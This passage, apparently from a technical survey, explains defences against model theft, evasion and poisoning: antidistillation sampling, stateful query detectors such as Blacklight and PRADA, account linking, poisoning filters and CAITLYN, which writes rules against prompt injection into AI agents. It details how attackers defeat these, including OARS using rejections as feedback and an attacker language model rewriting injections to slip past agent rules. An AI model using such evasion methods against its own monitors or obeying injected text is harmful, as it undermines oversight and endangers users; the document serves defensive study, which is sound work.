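Training on a token changes a model so that it chooses that token more often. If the worsened proxy favours the token, training on it tends to push a student in the same harmful direction. The teacher picks each token with a probability proportional to

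exp(log p / T + λ · Δ)

where p is the token's original probability, T is the usual setting for randomness, Δ is the difference from step 3 divided by the size of the change in step 2, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose T = 1 and two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%. If Δ is −1 for the first and +1 for the second, λ = 0.2 makes them almost equally likely. The teacher therefore chooses its preferred token less often, which can make its own answers worse.

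Savani and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The teacher still solved 70% of them while producing text that left the student worse than if it had not trained on that text. Getting the same effect just by making the teacher's choices more random reduced its accuracy to 20%.

Two studies from 2026 found that copiers can recover most of what the defence takes away. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used the same models and 5,231 problems, with settings that kept the teacher's accuracy at 70% or more. They first deleted the repetitive passages that the defence often causes, which took no extra queries and made the student better than an untrained one at every setting. They then queried the teacher again when its answer was wrong. Using twice as many queries as problems, they restored the student's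 performance almost fully at the three weakest settings.

The second step requires a way to check answers, but an honest user who needs a correct solution would also ask again. Libon and colleagues therefore argue that evaluators should allow the copier at least as many retries as an honest user would need. When they fixed the first word of each response, which some services allow, the student gained about 5 more percentage points. They cite a 2026 paper by Allouah and colleagues, in which a student that gave more weight to the most useful texts learned much more than earlier tests had suggested.

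In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) tested a copier who continues training the student model after distillation, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct solutions. Defense settings that lowered the teacher's performance by 10% or 30% harmed the student at first, but after reinforcement learning it did almost as well as a student trained on unaltered text. The harm lasted only at a setting that lowered the teacher's performance by 86%. The student had only half a billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger models. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial service. As a separate measure, companies already hide the reasoning text.

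### Choosing between the measures

The choice depends on which information honest users can do without and which response the owner expects from an attacker:

| Measure | Feedback removed | Cost to honest users | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | All scores | They can't pick out doubtful cases | Label-only search, copying with suitable data |
| Rounding | Small score differences | Less precise scores | Jumps at known points |
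| Random noise | Reliable comparisons between single answers | Some wrong or inaccurate answers | Averaging, larger trial changes |
| Adversarial Attack on Attackers | The true direction of score changes | Misleading confidence | Switching search direction, using labels |
| Prediction Poisoning | Useful probabilities for training | Misleading probabilities, some accuracy at stronger settings | Training on labels |
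| Calibrated proof of work | None, but answers cost more | Up to twice the time | Ordinary-looking queries, perhaps many accounts |
| ADAGE | Correct answers for accounts with wide-ranging queries | Errors for users with broad interests | Many repeats, knowledge of communities, perhaps many accounts |
| Antidistillation sampling | Some of the text's training value | Worse answers | Cleaning the text, retries, further training |

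## Detecting attacks from sequences of queries

An owner who records past queries can look for attacks without changing any answers. *Stateful detection* does this by comparing a request with earlier ones. In the toy fraud filter, the attacker tested five orders around (1.6, 2.8) to find which way the boundary faces. Each order looks like an ordinary purchase, but few customers would try five orders all within $16 and 16 kilometres of one another.

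Evasion searches use near-duplicate queries because they measure how small changes to an input affect the target's response. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found in *Blacklight* that consecutive queries in three attacks on ImageNet were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than randomly chosen pictures. An attacker extracting a model learns little from near-duplicates and so spreads the queries out. But many such attackers, including the one in Papernot and colleagues' work, make new inputs by moving old ones a fixed distance, which gives the distances between queries an unusual pattern.

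### Comparing a query with its nearest neighbours

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, designed a detector that watches each account separately:

1. A neural network turns every picture into 256 numbers. Its training gives shifted, rotated or brightened versions of a picture similar numbers.
2. The detector finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances to the new one.
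3. If the average is below a threshold, the owner closes the account and clears its history.

They set the threshold so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures would trigger it if someone sent them all in random order. They then ran label-only attacks and counted detections per successful evasion, which is also the number of accounts the attacker would lose:

| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Detections |
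|---|---|---|---|
| Natural evolution strategies | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| Natural evolution strategies, adapted | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |

The first two attacks set off the detector once every 51 queries, the most often they can, because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. An attacker who finds a search that takes fewer queries therefore needs fewer accounts, however well the detector recognises similar pictures.

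The adapted attack used *query blinding*. The attacker alters each picture before sending it, in a way that should not change its label, and treats the answer as the answer for the original. In the most effective version, a neural network learned to make the alterations. This version set off the detector once every 138 queries. Against a simpler detector that compared pixels directly, it caused only 12 detections per successful attack, so the 256-number encoding made a large difference.

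The encoding also saves storage. At two bytes per number, a query takes 512 bytes. An account that sent 1,800 queries a minute for 100 hours would send 10.8 million queries and need 5.5 GB, but most users would need far less.

The detector can't detect evasions that an attacker develops on a surrogate model, so Chen and colleagues suggest combining it with adversarial training. It also offers no protection against an attacker who will accept any misclassified picture. Their classifier was 92% accurate, so such an attacker could expect to find an error after trying about 13 random pictures.

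### Fingerprints shared by all accounts

Blacklight compares each query with those from all accounts, so splitting a search among accounts doesn't help the attacker. It processes a picture as follows:

1. Round the pixel values coarsely, so that tiny changes disappear.
2. Write the values in one long row, and compute a hash from every stretch of 20 neighbouring values and a secret number. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values and so gives 3,053 hashes.
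3. Keep the 50 highest hashes as the picture's fingerprint.
4. Reject the query if more than 25 of these hashes match those of any stored fingerprint.

Changing one value affects at most 20 stretches, less than 1% of the hashes. To replace half the fingerprint, an attacker has to change about half the stretches. This takes changes to at least 77 values spread across the picture, each large enough to alter the rounded value. Without the secret number, the attacker can't tell which stretches supplied the fingerprint.

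Li and colleagues tested five attacks on four sets of pictures. The Boundary Attack was the hardest to spot, because it starts from a different picture and approaches the original slowly:

| Data | Queries until detection, Boundary Attack | Queries until detection, other attacks | Share of queries detected, Boundary Attack | Share of queries detected, other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 19 | 2 to 6 | 61.6% | 98.3% to 99.9% |
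| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 22 | 2 to 6 | 64.0% | 98.0% to 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 28 | 2 to 6 | 68.8% | 96.4% to 99.6% |
| ImageNet | 48 | 2 to 7 | 94.9% | 95.2% to 99.9% |

Blacklight detected every attack, and when it rejected suspicious queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Without Blacklight, four of the five attacks usually failed on MNIST anyway, so that result is weak evidence for the defence, but all five normally succeeded on CIFAR-10 within a few thousand queries. The false positive rate on ordinary test pictures was below 0.1%. Storing a fingerprint of 50 hashes takes up to 1,600 bytes, or 1.6 GB per million queries, which Li and colleagues give as 2 GB.

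Li and colleagues also ran Chen and colleagues' detector on CIFAR-10. It caught less than 2% of the attack queries, and attackers who carried on after being detected succeeded in 78% to 100% of cases. The detection rate was low mostly because the detector clears its history after every alarm, so it can catch at most one query in 51. Chen and colleagues relied on closing the account to stop the attacker, while Li and colleagues assumed that the attacker would switch to another account.

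Blacklight's operator has to clear the stored query fingerprints from time to time, so an attacker can stop at each rejection and resume after the next reset. With daily resets, the fastest of the five attacks would take 1,092 days.

### Testing the distances between queries

*PRADA* (2018) describes a detector for extraction. It doesn't look for near-duplicates but checks whether the distances between an account's queries vary as they would for an honest user:

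1. For each new query, measure the distance to the nearest earlier query that received the same label. To save memory, the detector keeps only some of the earlier queries.
2. Once there are more than 100 distances, leave out any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean.
3. Calculate how closely the rest follow a normal distribution, the bell curve.
4. Report an attack if the fit is worse than a threshold δ.

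The measure of fit comes from the Shapiro-Wilk test:

W = (Σ aᵢ · x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here x₍ᵢ₎ are the distances in order of size, x̄ is their mean, and aᵢ are constants that depend on the values expected in an ordered sample from a normal distribution. W is 1 for a perfect fit. The distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 give W = 0.99, while 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5 give W = 0.55. A copier who keeps moving inputs by the same amount produces distances more like the second set.

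The tests used classifiers of digits and traffic signs. T-RND is a variant of Papernot and colleagues' attack that takes larger steps in random directions:

| Target | δ | False positives | Queries until detection, Papernot | Queries until detection, T-RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.96 | 0% | 120 | 130 |
| GTSRB | 0.87 | 0% | 430 | missed |
| GTSRB | 0.90 | 0.6% | 430 | missed |
| GTSRB | 0.94 | 0.1% | 430 | 440 |

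The false positive rate is the share of blocks of 50 honest queries with at least one alarm. The last row leaves out honest users whose cars photograph the same sign repeatedly as they approach it. These cars caused many false alarms at that threshold. *PRADA* keeps the pictures themselves, so an account with 6,000 queries took up between 1 and 30 MB of storage.

Most of PRADA's alarms came soon after the attacker switched from real pictures to artificial ones, after 100 queries on MNIST and 430 on GTSRB. An attacker who sends only real pictures never makes that switch, so *D-ADD* (2025), which proposes a newer defence, judges PRADA unsuitable for detecting Knockoff Nets. *ES Attack* (2020) reports that PRADA also detected none of 300,000 artificial pictures sent to an MNIST classifier, and that it responds too slowly for a commercial service.

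A copier who knows the test can also send useless queries that make the distances look normal. The PRADA paper estimates that this takes 3 to 10 extra queries for each useful one. It describes this as a lower bound, because the estimate uses suitable distances without finding pictures that produce them.

### Rejections as feedback

When a detector rejects a query, the attacker learns that the query was too similar to an earlier one. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) introduces OARS, an attack strategy that uses this information. The attacker first tries changes of different sizes to find the smallest that mostly avoids rejection. During the search that follows, the attacker replaces any rejected query with another random one.

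Suppose the shop refuses to evaluate any order within 0.3 of one it has already evaluated, and the attacker has found the boundary point (1.6, 2.8). The shop doesn't answer test orders at distances of 0.1 and 0.2 from that point, but it answers one at 0.4. At that distance, four of the attacker's original five directions work. The fifth, (0, 1), leads to an order only 0.25 from the one in the first direction, so the shop refuses it. The attacker tries (0, −1) instead and learns that the filter accepts that order. The five answers give the same estimate of the boundary's direction as before, 7 degrees off. On a curved boundary, larger steps would make the estimate worse, so the attacker looks for the smallest step that gets an answer.

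Feng and colleagues added this strategy to existing attacks on models protected by Blacklight. SurFree, in the last row, is a label-only attack that searches random directions without estimating a gradient:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, query blinding | CIFAR-10, OARS | ImageNet, OARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural evolution strategies | 0% | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| Square Attack | 0% | 33% | 93% | 84% |
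| HopSkipJumpAttack | 0% | 0% | 82% | 50% |
| Boundary Attack | 0% | 0% | 98% | 38% |
| SurFree | 0% | 1% | 81% | 93% |

The ordinary attacks in this comparison stopped at the first rejection, so some of the improvement could come just from continuing after rejections. That can't explain most of it, because Li and colleagues' attackers also continued and still failed. Natural evolution strategies and HopSkipJumpAttack also had 0% success on CIFAR-10 when they replaced rejected queries without first adjusting the size of the changes.

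The defence still made attacks slightly more expensive. On CIFAR-10, natural evolution strategies needed about 1,500 queries instead of 900, which would cost less than a dollar more at commercial prices. The largest increase was about $18, for HopSkipJumpAttack on ImageNet.

A stricter threshold raised Blacklight's false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9% on about a million pictures, yet every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Combining Blacklight with a second detector left success rates between 63% and 95%. The model's owner could answer suspicious queries with noise instead of rejecting them, but Feng and colleagues point out that an attacker could recognise this from the pattern of answers.

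The strategy also worked on text, though less well. On film reviews, an attack that swaps words for synonyms succeeded 100% of the time without Blacklight and 0% with it. An attacker who adjusted the amount of editing in response to rejections succeeded 78% of the time, but had to change a fifth of the words on average.

Chen and colleagues expected attackers to learn from closed accounts. They calculated that each closure reveals at most about 5.6 bits about the encoder, so learning to fool it would probably take thousands of accounts. As a precaution, they suggested closing accounts only at preset query counts. But attackers can succeed without fooling the encoder. Feng and colleagues ran standard attacks that use few queries, switching accounts when necessary, and needed between 2 and 21 accounts per evasion, including one to find out that the owner was banning accounts.

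*MalProtect* (2023) describes a stateful defence for malware detectors and reports that at most about 18% of attacks got past it, compared with over 60% in most tests of earlier stateful defences. It appeared a month before OARS, so this figure is unlikely to show how well the defence would work against an attacker who adapts to rejections as OARS does.

### Limits on what a detector can achieve

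If attackers make their queries less similar to each other, a similarity detector has to lower its threshold for suspicion to catch them, which also makes it flag more honest users. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) analyse this trade-off mathematically in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. They derive upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of methods for measuring similarity, and study how the trade-off affects an attack's progress. Developers had mostly chosen such methods and thresholds by hand, based on what worked in tests.

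The false positive rate also grows with the number of stored queries. If two unrelated honest queries look similar with probability p, a new honest query matches at least one of m stored queries with a probability of about m · p, as long as m · p is small. With a million stored queries, a false positive rate of 0.1% requires p to be one in a billion. An owner who tests a shared store holding 10,000 queries and then runs it with a million could therefore see a false positive rate up to 100 times higher.

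Karchmer (2022) proved a limit on detecting model extraction in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*. The theorem covers detectors that examine only the distribution of a client's queries, run in polynomial time and let honest clients use the model freely. If a decision tree of moderate size could represent the model, an attacker can copy it with queries that no such detector can tell from honest ones. The proof assumes that learning parity with noise, a problem some cryptography also relies on, is very hard to solve. A detector may still catch particular attacks, and the theorem does not apply to owners who also use other evidence, such as payment details.

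### How many flagged users are attackers

Even an accurate detector mostly flags honest users if attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of a million users are attackers, and the detector catches 95% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest users. It flags 95 attackers and about 1,000 honest users. The share of flagged users who are attackers is

95 / (95 + 1,000) = 8.7%

or fewer than one in eleven. Catching all 100 attackers would raise this only to 9.1%. Reducing the false positive rate helps far more:

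| False positive rate | Honest users flagged | Attackers among flagged users |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% |

These rates are per user, whereas Chen and colleagues' 0.1% is per query. If false alarms were independent, an honest user who sent 1,000 queries would have a 63% chance of at least one. But they probably cluster among people with unusual habits, such as photographers who upload bursts of nearly identical pictures. An assessor should therefore measure false alarms on the complete query histories of real users.

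A second, independent check can make the result usable. If it confirms 90% of the flagged attackers but only 1% of the flagged honest users, about 86 attackers and 10 honest users remain. A second detector that also measures similarity would not be independent, because it would tend to flag the same photographers.

### Linking accounts

An attacker who spreads 100,000 queries over 1,000 accounts sends only 100 from each. PRADA would never test these accounts, because it needs more than 100 distances. With 2,000 accounts and 50 queries from each, Chen and colleagues' detector would never have the 50 earlier queries it needs. Blacklight, which uses a store shared across accounts, would still find near-duplicates, but an attacker who copies a model using varied pictures doesn't send any.

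The owner therefore has to work out which accounts belong together. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) observes that some stateful defences assume they can tie queries to one person through an account or an IP address, and that attackers hardly cooperate. Several signals can help, but each has innocent explanations or an easy way around it:

| Signal | Why honest users may share it | How an attacker can avoid it |
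|---|---|---|
| IP address | Universities, offices and mobile networks share addresses | Rent addresses or use hijacked computers |
| Payment card or phone number | Families and companies share them | Buy more cards or numbers |
| Device or browser details | Many people own the same model | Change the settings |
| Time of registration and use | A class may sign up together | Spread the activity out |
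| Similar or complementary queries | Many people send the same popular picture | Choose varied queries at random |

The base-rate problem is worse for links than for users, because a million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. A signal that wrongly links one pair in a billion would still create about 500 false links. Chains of links add further errors. If A shares a card with B, and B shares an address with 300 students, an owner who treats all links as equally strong would put 302 people in one group. A safer rule would require two unrelated signals and ignore any address that hundreds of people use.

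Linking also means collecting data on every user to find a few attackers. Chen and colleagues name privacy as one reason to store encodings instead of pictures, and Blacklight's hashes reveal even less about the picture. Neither method hides that two accounts sent similar material, which could itself be sensitive if, for example, two patients uploaded photographs of the same rare condition. Owners can limit the risk by keeping link data separate from other records and deleting it after a fixed time, although deleting it early helps attackers who are willing to wait between queries.

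Storing only hashes also makes appeals harder, because a reviewer can see that two queries matched but not whether they were holiday photographs or steps in an attack. The owner could keep the original queries only for flagged accounts and only until the appeal period ends. The reviewer also has to decide how much to explain. An honest student needs to know that the problem was a shared address, but an attacker could use the same explanation to learn which signal to avoid. The owner could give the general reason, such as a suspected link to other accounts, and let the user respond with evidence, without disclosing the exact rule or threshold.

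The response should depend on how strong the evidence is. Li and colleagues preferred rejecting single queries to banning accounts, partly because a mistaken rejection does little harm to an honest user. In the example above, automatically banning every flagged user would shut out more than ten honest people for each attacker. Reviewing all 1,095 cases at ten minutes each would take about 180 hours, while reviewing only the 96 that remain after a second check would take 16 hours.

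## Protecting retraining and updating defences over time

Owners retrain their models to keep up with new customers and new attacks, but each retraining gives attackers a chance to plant data. Updating a detector with examples of recent attacks carries the same risk. Owners can guard against this by checking the incoming data, changing how the model trains, and testing the retrained model before release.

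### Checks from data collection to release

A mail service that retrains its filter every week on the messages its users report as junk can record which account sent each report and when. If an account later turns out to belong to an attacker, the service can delete everything that account contributed and train again. But the records don't show which accounts are malicious, and an attacker who takes over an honest user's account also gets its good history.

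The service can also cap each account's influence. If it counts at most five reports per account each week, an attacker needs 400 accounts to make 2,000 reports against a rival's newsletter count in one week. The cap works only if accounts are expensive or the service can detect that the same person controls them. It would have done little against Nelson and colleagues' dictionary attack, in which 101 very long messages ruined a spam filter, because 101 accounts could each have sent one. Limiting the number of different words per message would probably have helped more.

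Before releasing a new filter, the service can test it on messages whose labels its own staff have checked. This would catch the dictionary attack but may miss gradual poisoning. If the test allows each new filter to be up to half a percentage point less accurate than the last, accuracy can fall by five points over ten releases without any filter failing. The service should therefore also compare each new filter with an old one it trusts. The test set also needs to be large. For a filter that is 95% accurate, the standard error on 1,000 messages is 0.7 points, so a measured loss of half a point could be due to chance.

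Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) point out in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* that owners can measure a general loss of performance but have no real way of noticing an attack that affects only a chosen input, such as one message. An owner who discovers tampering may also not know which data is still clean enough to test with.

Keeping earlier versions of a model lets its owner undo a poisoning attack once someone notices it. An owner who keeps only the last four weekly versions can't undo poisoning that began ten weeks ago. The owner also has to remove the planted data, or the next retraining will repeat the damage. Restoring an old spam filter may also let through spam that later versions had learned to catch.

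### Filtering out planted data

Filters remove training examples that look unusual. Suppose a shop's honest orders average $100, and it discards any order more than $450 away from the average of its batch of 100. If an attacker plants one order for $600, the average rises to $105 and the shop discards the planted order. If the attacker plants 20 of them, the average rises to $200, and the shop keeps them all because they are $400 away. Measuring from the median instead would keep the reference point near $100, but an attacker who knows the rule can still plant orders for $540.

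Koh, Steinhardt and Liang argued in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) that this weakness is general. As Geiping and colleagues summarize the argument, an attacker can design poison that scores low on whatever measure of abnormality a filter uses.

Geiping and colleagues compared several defences on CIFAR-10 pictures. The first attack, feature collision, slightly alters 1% of the training pictures so that the model represents them internally much like one chosen target picture and then gives the target their label. The second puts a small Firefox logo on 5% of the training pictures, which creates a backdoor that the logo triggers.

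| Defence | Collision success | Model accuracy | Backdoor success | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.0% | 79.7% | 91.7% |
| Spectral signatures (filter) | 0% | 92.1% | 83.9% | 77.4% |
| Activation clustering (filter) | 0% | 91.3% | 86.8% | 80.4% |
| Deep k-NN (filter) | 75% | 91.9% | 77.0% | 91.0% |
| Differentially private training | 85% | 69.8% | 94.4% | 69.2% |
| Adversarial training against poisoning | 10% | 88.6% | 25.6% | 91.2% |

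Two filters stopped the collision attack completely. The researchers call this setting ideal for filters because many planted pictures cluster around one target. Against the logo attack, the same two filters lowered the model's accuracy by more than ten points without reducing the attack's success. Differentially private training, which adds noise so that no single example has much influence on the model, did badly in both tests.

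### Training against simulated poison

The last row shows the researchers' own defence. It applies the idea of adversarial training to poisoning, which means the owner has to simulate attacks during training:

1. Split each small batch of training pictures at random into "poisons" and "targets".
2. Choose a wrong label for the targets.
3. Slightly alter the poisons, using a known poisoning attack, so that training on them would push the model towards that wrong label.
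4. Train on the altered poisons and the targets, all with their original labels.

The model thus learns to classify the targets correctly despite the poison. In the collision test, the owner simulated the same attack the attacker then used. The researchers also trained models against gradient matching, which alters the planted pictures so that they change the model as a mislabelled target would. The owner can run this attack for five steps instead of the usual 250, because they can aim it at the actual model, while an outside attacker has to use a surrogate.

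For a defence-aware test, Geiping and colleagues let the attacker train a surrogate with exactly the same defence and settings. If the owner retrained only part of an existing model, the attacker also had that model. These are the results when the owner trained against gradient matching, whichever attack followed:

| Attack | What the owner retrained | Success without defence | Success with defence |
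|---|---|---|---|
| MetaPoison | A new model | 69.5% | 10.0% |
| Gradient matching | A new model | 90.0% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | All layers of an existing model | 80.0% | 8.3% |
| Poison Frogs | The last layer | 100% | 0% |
| Hidden trigger backdoor | The last layer | 55.6% | 3.3% |

The defence also worked against attacks that were not used in its training. But the researchers ran only about 20 trials per attack, and an attack with a true success rate of 14% would fail all 20 about 5% of the time. They also tried a second defence-aware attack, which simulated the defence while designing the poison, but it worked less well than the first.

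In the collision test, the defence lowered accuracy by 3.3 points and lengthened training from eight minutes to 40. The owner also has to decide in advance how large a change to each picture to defend against, and what it might look like. For the logo backdoor, the owner pasted pieces of other pictures into the training images. When the owner pasted in random noise instead, the logo still triggered the backdoor 66% of the time.

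### Letting separate models vote

A test against known attacks can't rule out a better one. Levine and Feizi (2021) proposed a defence with a mathematical guarantee, which limits how many predictions a given number of planted examples can change:

1. Use a hash of each training example to assign it to one of many separate parts.
2. Train one model on each part.
3. Let the models vote on every new input.

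A planted example enters only one part, so it can change only one model and therefore only one vote. Moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up reduces the lead by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the number of planted examples that cannot change the result is

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

where t is 0 if the tie rule favours the original winner and 1 if it doesn't. With a vote of 150 to 100, 25 planted examples can at most produce a tie at 125. The vote therefore tolerates 25 if the original winner wins ties and 24 otherwise. An attacker who alters an existing example may affect two models, because the new hash can move the example to another part.

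The guarantee holds for any attack, including one by somebody who knows the whole defence. But it depends on the vote for each input, and a vote of 130 to 120 tolerates only four or five planted examples. More parts give more protection if the models remain equally united, but each model then has less to learn from. For 50,000 training pictures and a constant 60% majority, the trade-off looks like this:

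| Parts | Pictures per model | Vote | Planted examples tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 30 to 20 | 4 or 5 |
| 250 | 200 | 150 to 100 | 24 or 25 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 600 to 400 | 99 or 100 |

In practice, the majority would shrink as the models got worse. In Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, a copy trained in the ordinary way on 4,000 CIFAR-10 pictures was about nine percentage points less accurate than its target. Splitting the data into 250 parts would leave each model only 200 pictures. Voting recovers some of the lost accuracy because the models make different mistakes, but the owner has to run all 250 models for every prediction.

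A large service may face more than 25 planted examples. The 101 dictionary messages would reach about 83 of 250 models if the hash spread them at random, and more if the attacker could choose which parts they entered. The owner can put everything from one contributor into the same part, so the guarantee counts malicious contributors instead of planted examples. An attacker with one account could then change only one vote, even with thousands of messages, but the owner again has to stop attackers from opening many accounts.

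### When attacker and defender both learn

These defences follow fixed rules, so an attacker who can observe their effect has time to find a way around them. Some researchers therefore let the defence change too. In *On Adaptive Decision-Based Attacks and Defenses*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2024) describe label-only evasion as an *Adversarial Markov Game* between the attacker and the model's owner. Each side has a policy, a rule for choosing its next move from what it has seen so far. The attacker chooses queries, and the owner chooses whether to answer truthfully, refuse or mislead.

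The attacker gets a reward of 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failure, while the owner gets the opposite. Both can improve their policies through reinforcement learning. An attacker using HopSkipJumpAttack, for example, could learn how far apart to place test points and how much to rotate each picture to avoid a similarity detector.

A small example with invented success rates shows why both sides need to adapt. The owner can afford only one check per query, and the attacker can search in small or large steps:

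| Attacker | Owner checks for near-duplicates | Owner checks for wide-ranging queries |
|---|---|---|
| Small steps | 10% | 80% |
| Large steps | 60% | 20% |

If the owner always checks for near-duplicates, the attacker learns to take large steps and succeeds 60% of the time. If the owner instead uses that check in a random 55% of cases, large and small steps each succeed only about 42% of the time. An attacker who always took small steps would succeed only 10% of the time once the owner noticed.

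Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that adversarial training is necessary, but that making the model itself more robust can't fully stop label-only attacks. If the model always returns its true prediction, the attacker can keep improving the input. The owner therefore needs to be able to return a different answer, and needs a record of earlier queries to decide when to do so.

The longer paper, *The Adaptive Arms Race*, tests these ideas on image classifiers, first with one side learning and then with both. The learning attackers outperformed OARS, the strategy that uses a detector's rejections as feedback, and got past Blacklight even when it did not reveal its rejections. The researchers' new defence, which can mislead attackers and doesn't need to know which account sent a query, fully withstood OARS. But OARS relies on rejections, so this result is weaker evidence of how the defence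 would fare against attackers who have learned to recognize misleading answers. The researchers conclude from their theory and experiments that attackers who learn will inevitably get past defences that refuse or mislead them, so these defences have to learn too.

To train such a defence, an owner needs to know which attacks succeeded, and real attackers don't report that. So the owner has to train it against simulated attackers, and it may be weak against real attackers who behave differently.

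### Retraining a classifier over several rounds

*NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) measured what happens when both sides retrain repeatedly. The defender is a censor who blocks internet connections based on the size, direction and timing of the first 30 packets. The evader tries to make blocked traffic look like that of a particular permitted application. A program on the user's device and a relay beyond the censor can enlarge or delay packets, but can't shrink, remove or reorder them.

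In each round, the evader trained a new disguise using a surrogate classifier. The censor then trained a new classifier on the original data and an equal amount of disguised traffic with its true labels. The evader's success rate fell as follows:

| Times the censor had retrained | Evasion success | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.4% | – |
| 1 | 62.8% | −19.6 points |
| 2 | 52.4% | −10.4 points |
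| 3 | 46.8% | −5.6 points |
| 4 | 43.5% | −3.3 points |

If each drop stayed at about 0.6 times the previous one, evasion would level off just below 40%, but four rounds are too few to rely on this pattern. Evasion by the strongest competing method fell to 17.8%, so an owner who had tested only that method would have overestimated the benefit of retraining. The censor trained only on disguised traffic from the latest round, so it is unclear whether an older disguise would have worked again later.

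These figures are an upper bound on evasion because the evader saw all 30 packets before changing the first one. When the evader had to decide packet by packet, the average success rate against a censor who had not retrained was 33.2% on the same data and 5.6% on mobile traffic.

Wu and colleagues also changed what the classifier could see:

| Information used | Accuracy measure (macro F1) | Evasion success |
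|---|---|---|
| First 30 packets | 97.2% | 82.4% |
| First 50 packets | 98.8% | 43.6% |
| First 100 packets | 97.7% | 26.1% |
| First 30 packets, direction and timing only | 62.1% | 42.3% |
| First 30 packets, direction only | 41.5% | 2.7% |

Waiting for 20 more packets reduced evasion about as much as four rounds of retraining, and the classifier stayed accurate. But the evader still disguised only the first 30 packets. An evader that knew about the defence would disguise the later ones too, so the 43.6% result may not hold. Using only packet direction leaves the evader nothing to change, but makes the classifier too inaccurate to be useful.

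### Writing new rules after each missed attack

Retraining a whole model takes time, so some defences instead add a rule for each new attack. *CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for AI agents, programs in which a language model reads web pages and files and carries out tasks. Attackers can hide instructions in these pages and files, which is known as prompt injection. CAITLYN starts with a library of 24 defences, which are either simple scripts or instructions for a language model that checks the text.

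In CAITLYN, a language model proposes new rules when an attack gets through. A program then checks that each rule matches every sample of the missed attack and at most one of five harmless samples. This test is weak on its own, because a rule that wrongly matched a fifth of all harmless texts would pass the second condition 74% of the time. CAITLYN therefore also removes rules that look too broad before using them. In the main experiment, 77 attempts produced 24 accepted rules, and only four remained after this step.

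Those four rules cut the success rate of 200 new attacks from between 77% and 80% to about 39% on three different agents, but the effect varied widely by type of attack. Three of the nine families of attacks almost stopped working, four still succeeded at least 83% of the time, and the other two had never worked even without a defence. Half of the 200 cases had also been used to write rules. In a separate test on 100 cases that the system had not used, new rules raised the share of attacks detected only from 16% to 30%, with no increase in false positives. That test added the families one at a time. When the system received all the missed attacks together, it wrote no usable rules.

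Liang and colleagues then tested an attacker that could read the four rules. The attacker, a language model, could submit up to five rewrites of each of 113 attacks that the rules had blocked, and it learned whether each rewrite was blocked. It got 38 of the attacks (34%) through. In 50 of the other cases, the rules matched text that the experiment did not let the attacker change, such as the address to which an agent should send data. An attacker who can register a new address doesn't face that restriction. Of the 63 attacks that the attacker could fully rewrite, 60% got through.

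The researchers gave the 38 successful texts back to CAITLYN, which added one rule that caught them all. The false positive rate rose from 0.4% to 2.0%, so an agent that reads 10,000 harmless texts a day would wrongly block 200 of them instead of 40. The researchers did not let the attacker respond to the new rule, so the test shows that the system can close known gaps quickly but not whether the attacker would soon find others. If every update raised the false positive rate by the same amount, ten updates would bring it to about 16%.

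### Attacks on the update process

An attacker can also try to make the defence learn the wrong rule. They might hide attacks in texts that look like a competitor's invoices, hoping the new rule will block real invoices too. The five harmless samples would reveal the problem only if they included similar invoices. The dictionary attack uses the same method against a spam filter.

The risk is greater if many users share one rule library, because a single bad contribution could affect all of them. CAITLYN has an optional service for sharing attack samples and rules. Liang and colleagues discuss how an attacker could poison it with invented samples or harmful rules, but they did not test such an attack. As safeguards, sharing is off by default, no contributed rule becomes active automatically, and every contribution must pass automated checks and review by human experts. They acknowledge that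 a plausible contribution could still deceive the reviewers, and that an attacker who stole an operator's login could bypass the whole process.

The system also protects the model that writes the rules. That model receives only a summary of the missed attack, with features such as length and keywords, because the full text might contain instructions aimed at the model. The system waits an hour between updates and allows at most ten a day, so that a flood of attacks can't run up large bills. But an attacker could use up the ten updates with decoys and then send the real attack. An owner could reserve some updates for attacks that did harm, and could require samples from several unrelated users before adding a rule to a shared library.

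## Testing a defence against attackers who know it

Researchers designed existing attacks before a new defence appeared, so those attacks are not adapted to it. Testing the defence against them shows only whether it interferes with those particular attacks. Blacklight, for example, stopped the standard searches on CIFAR-10 but usually failed to stop searches that learned from its rejections.

Most of the papers discussed here call a defence-aware attack "adaptive", even if it uses no feedback from the target.

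### Defences that hid the gradient

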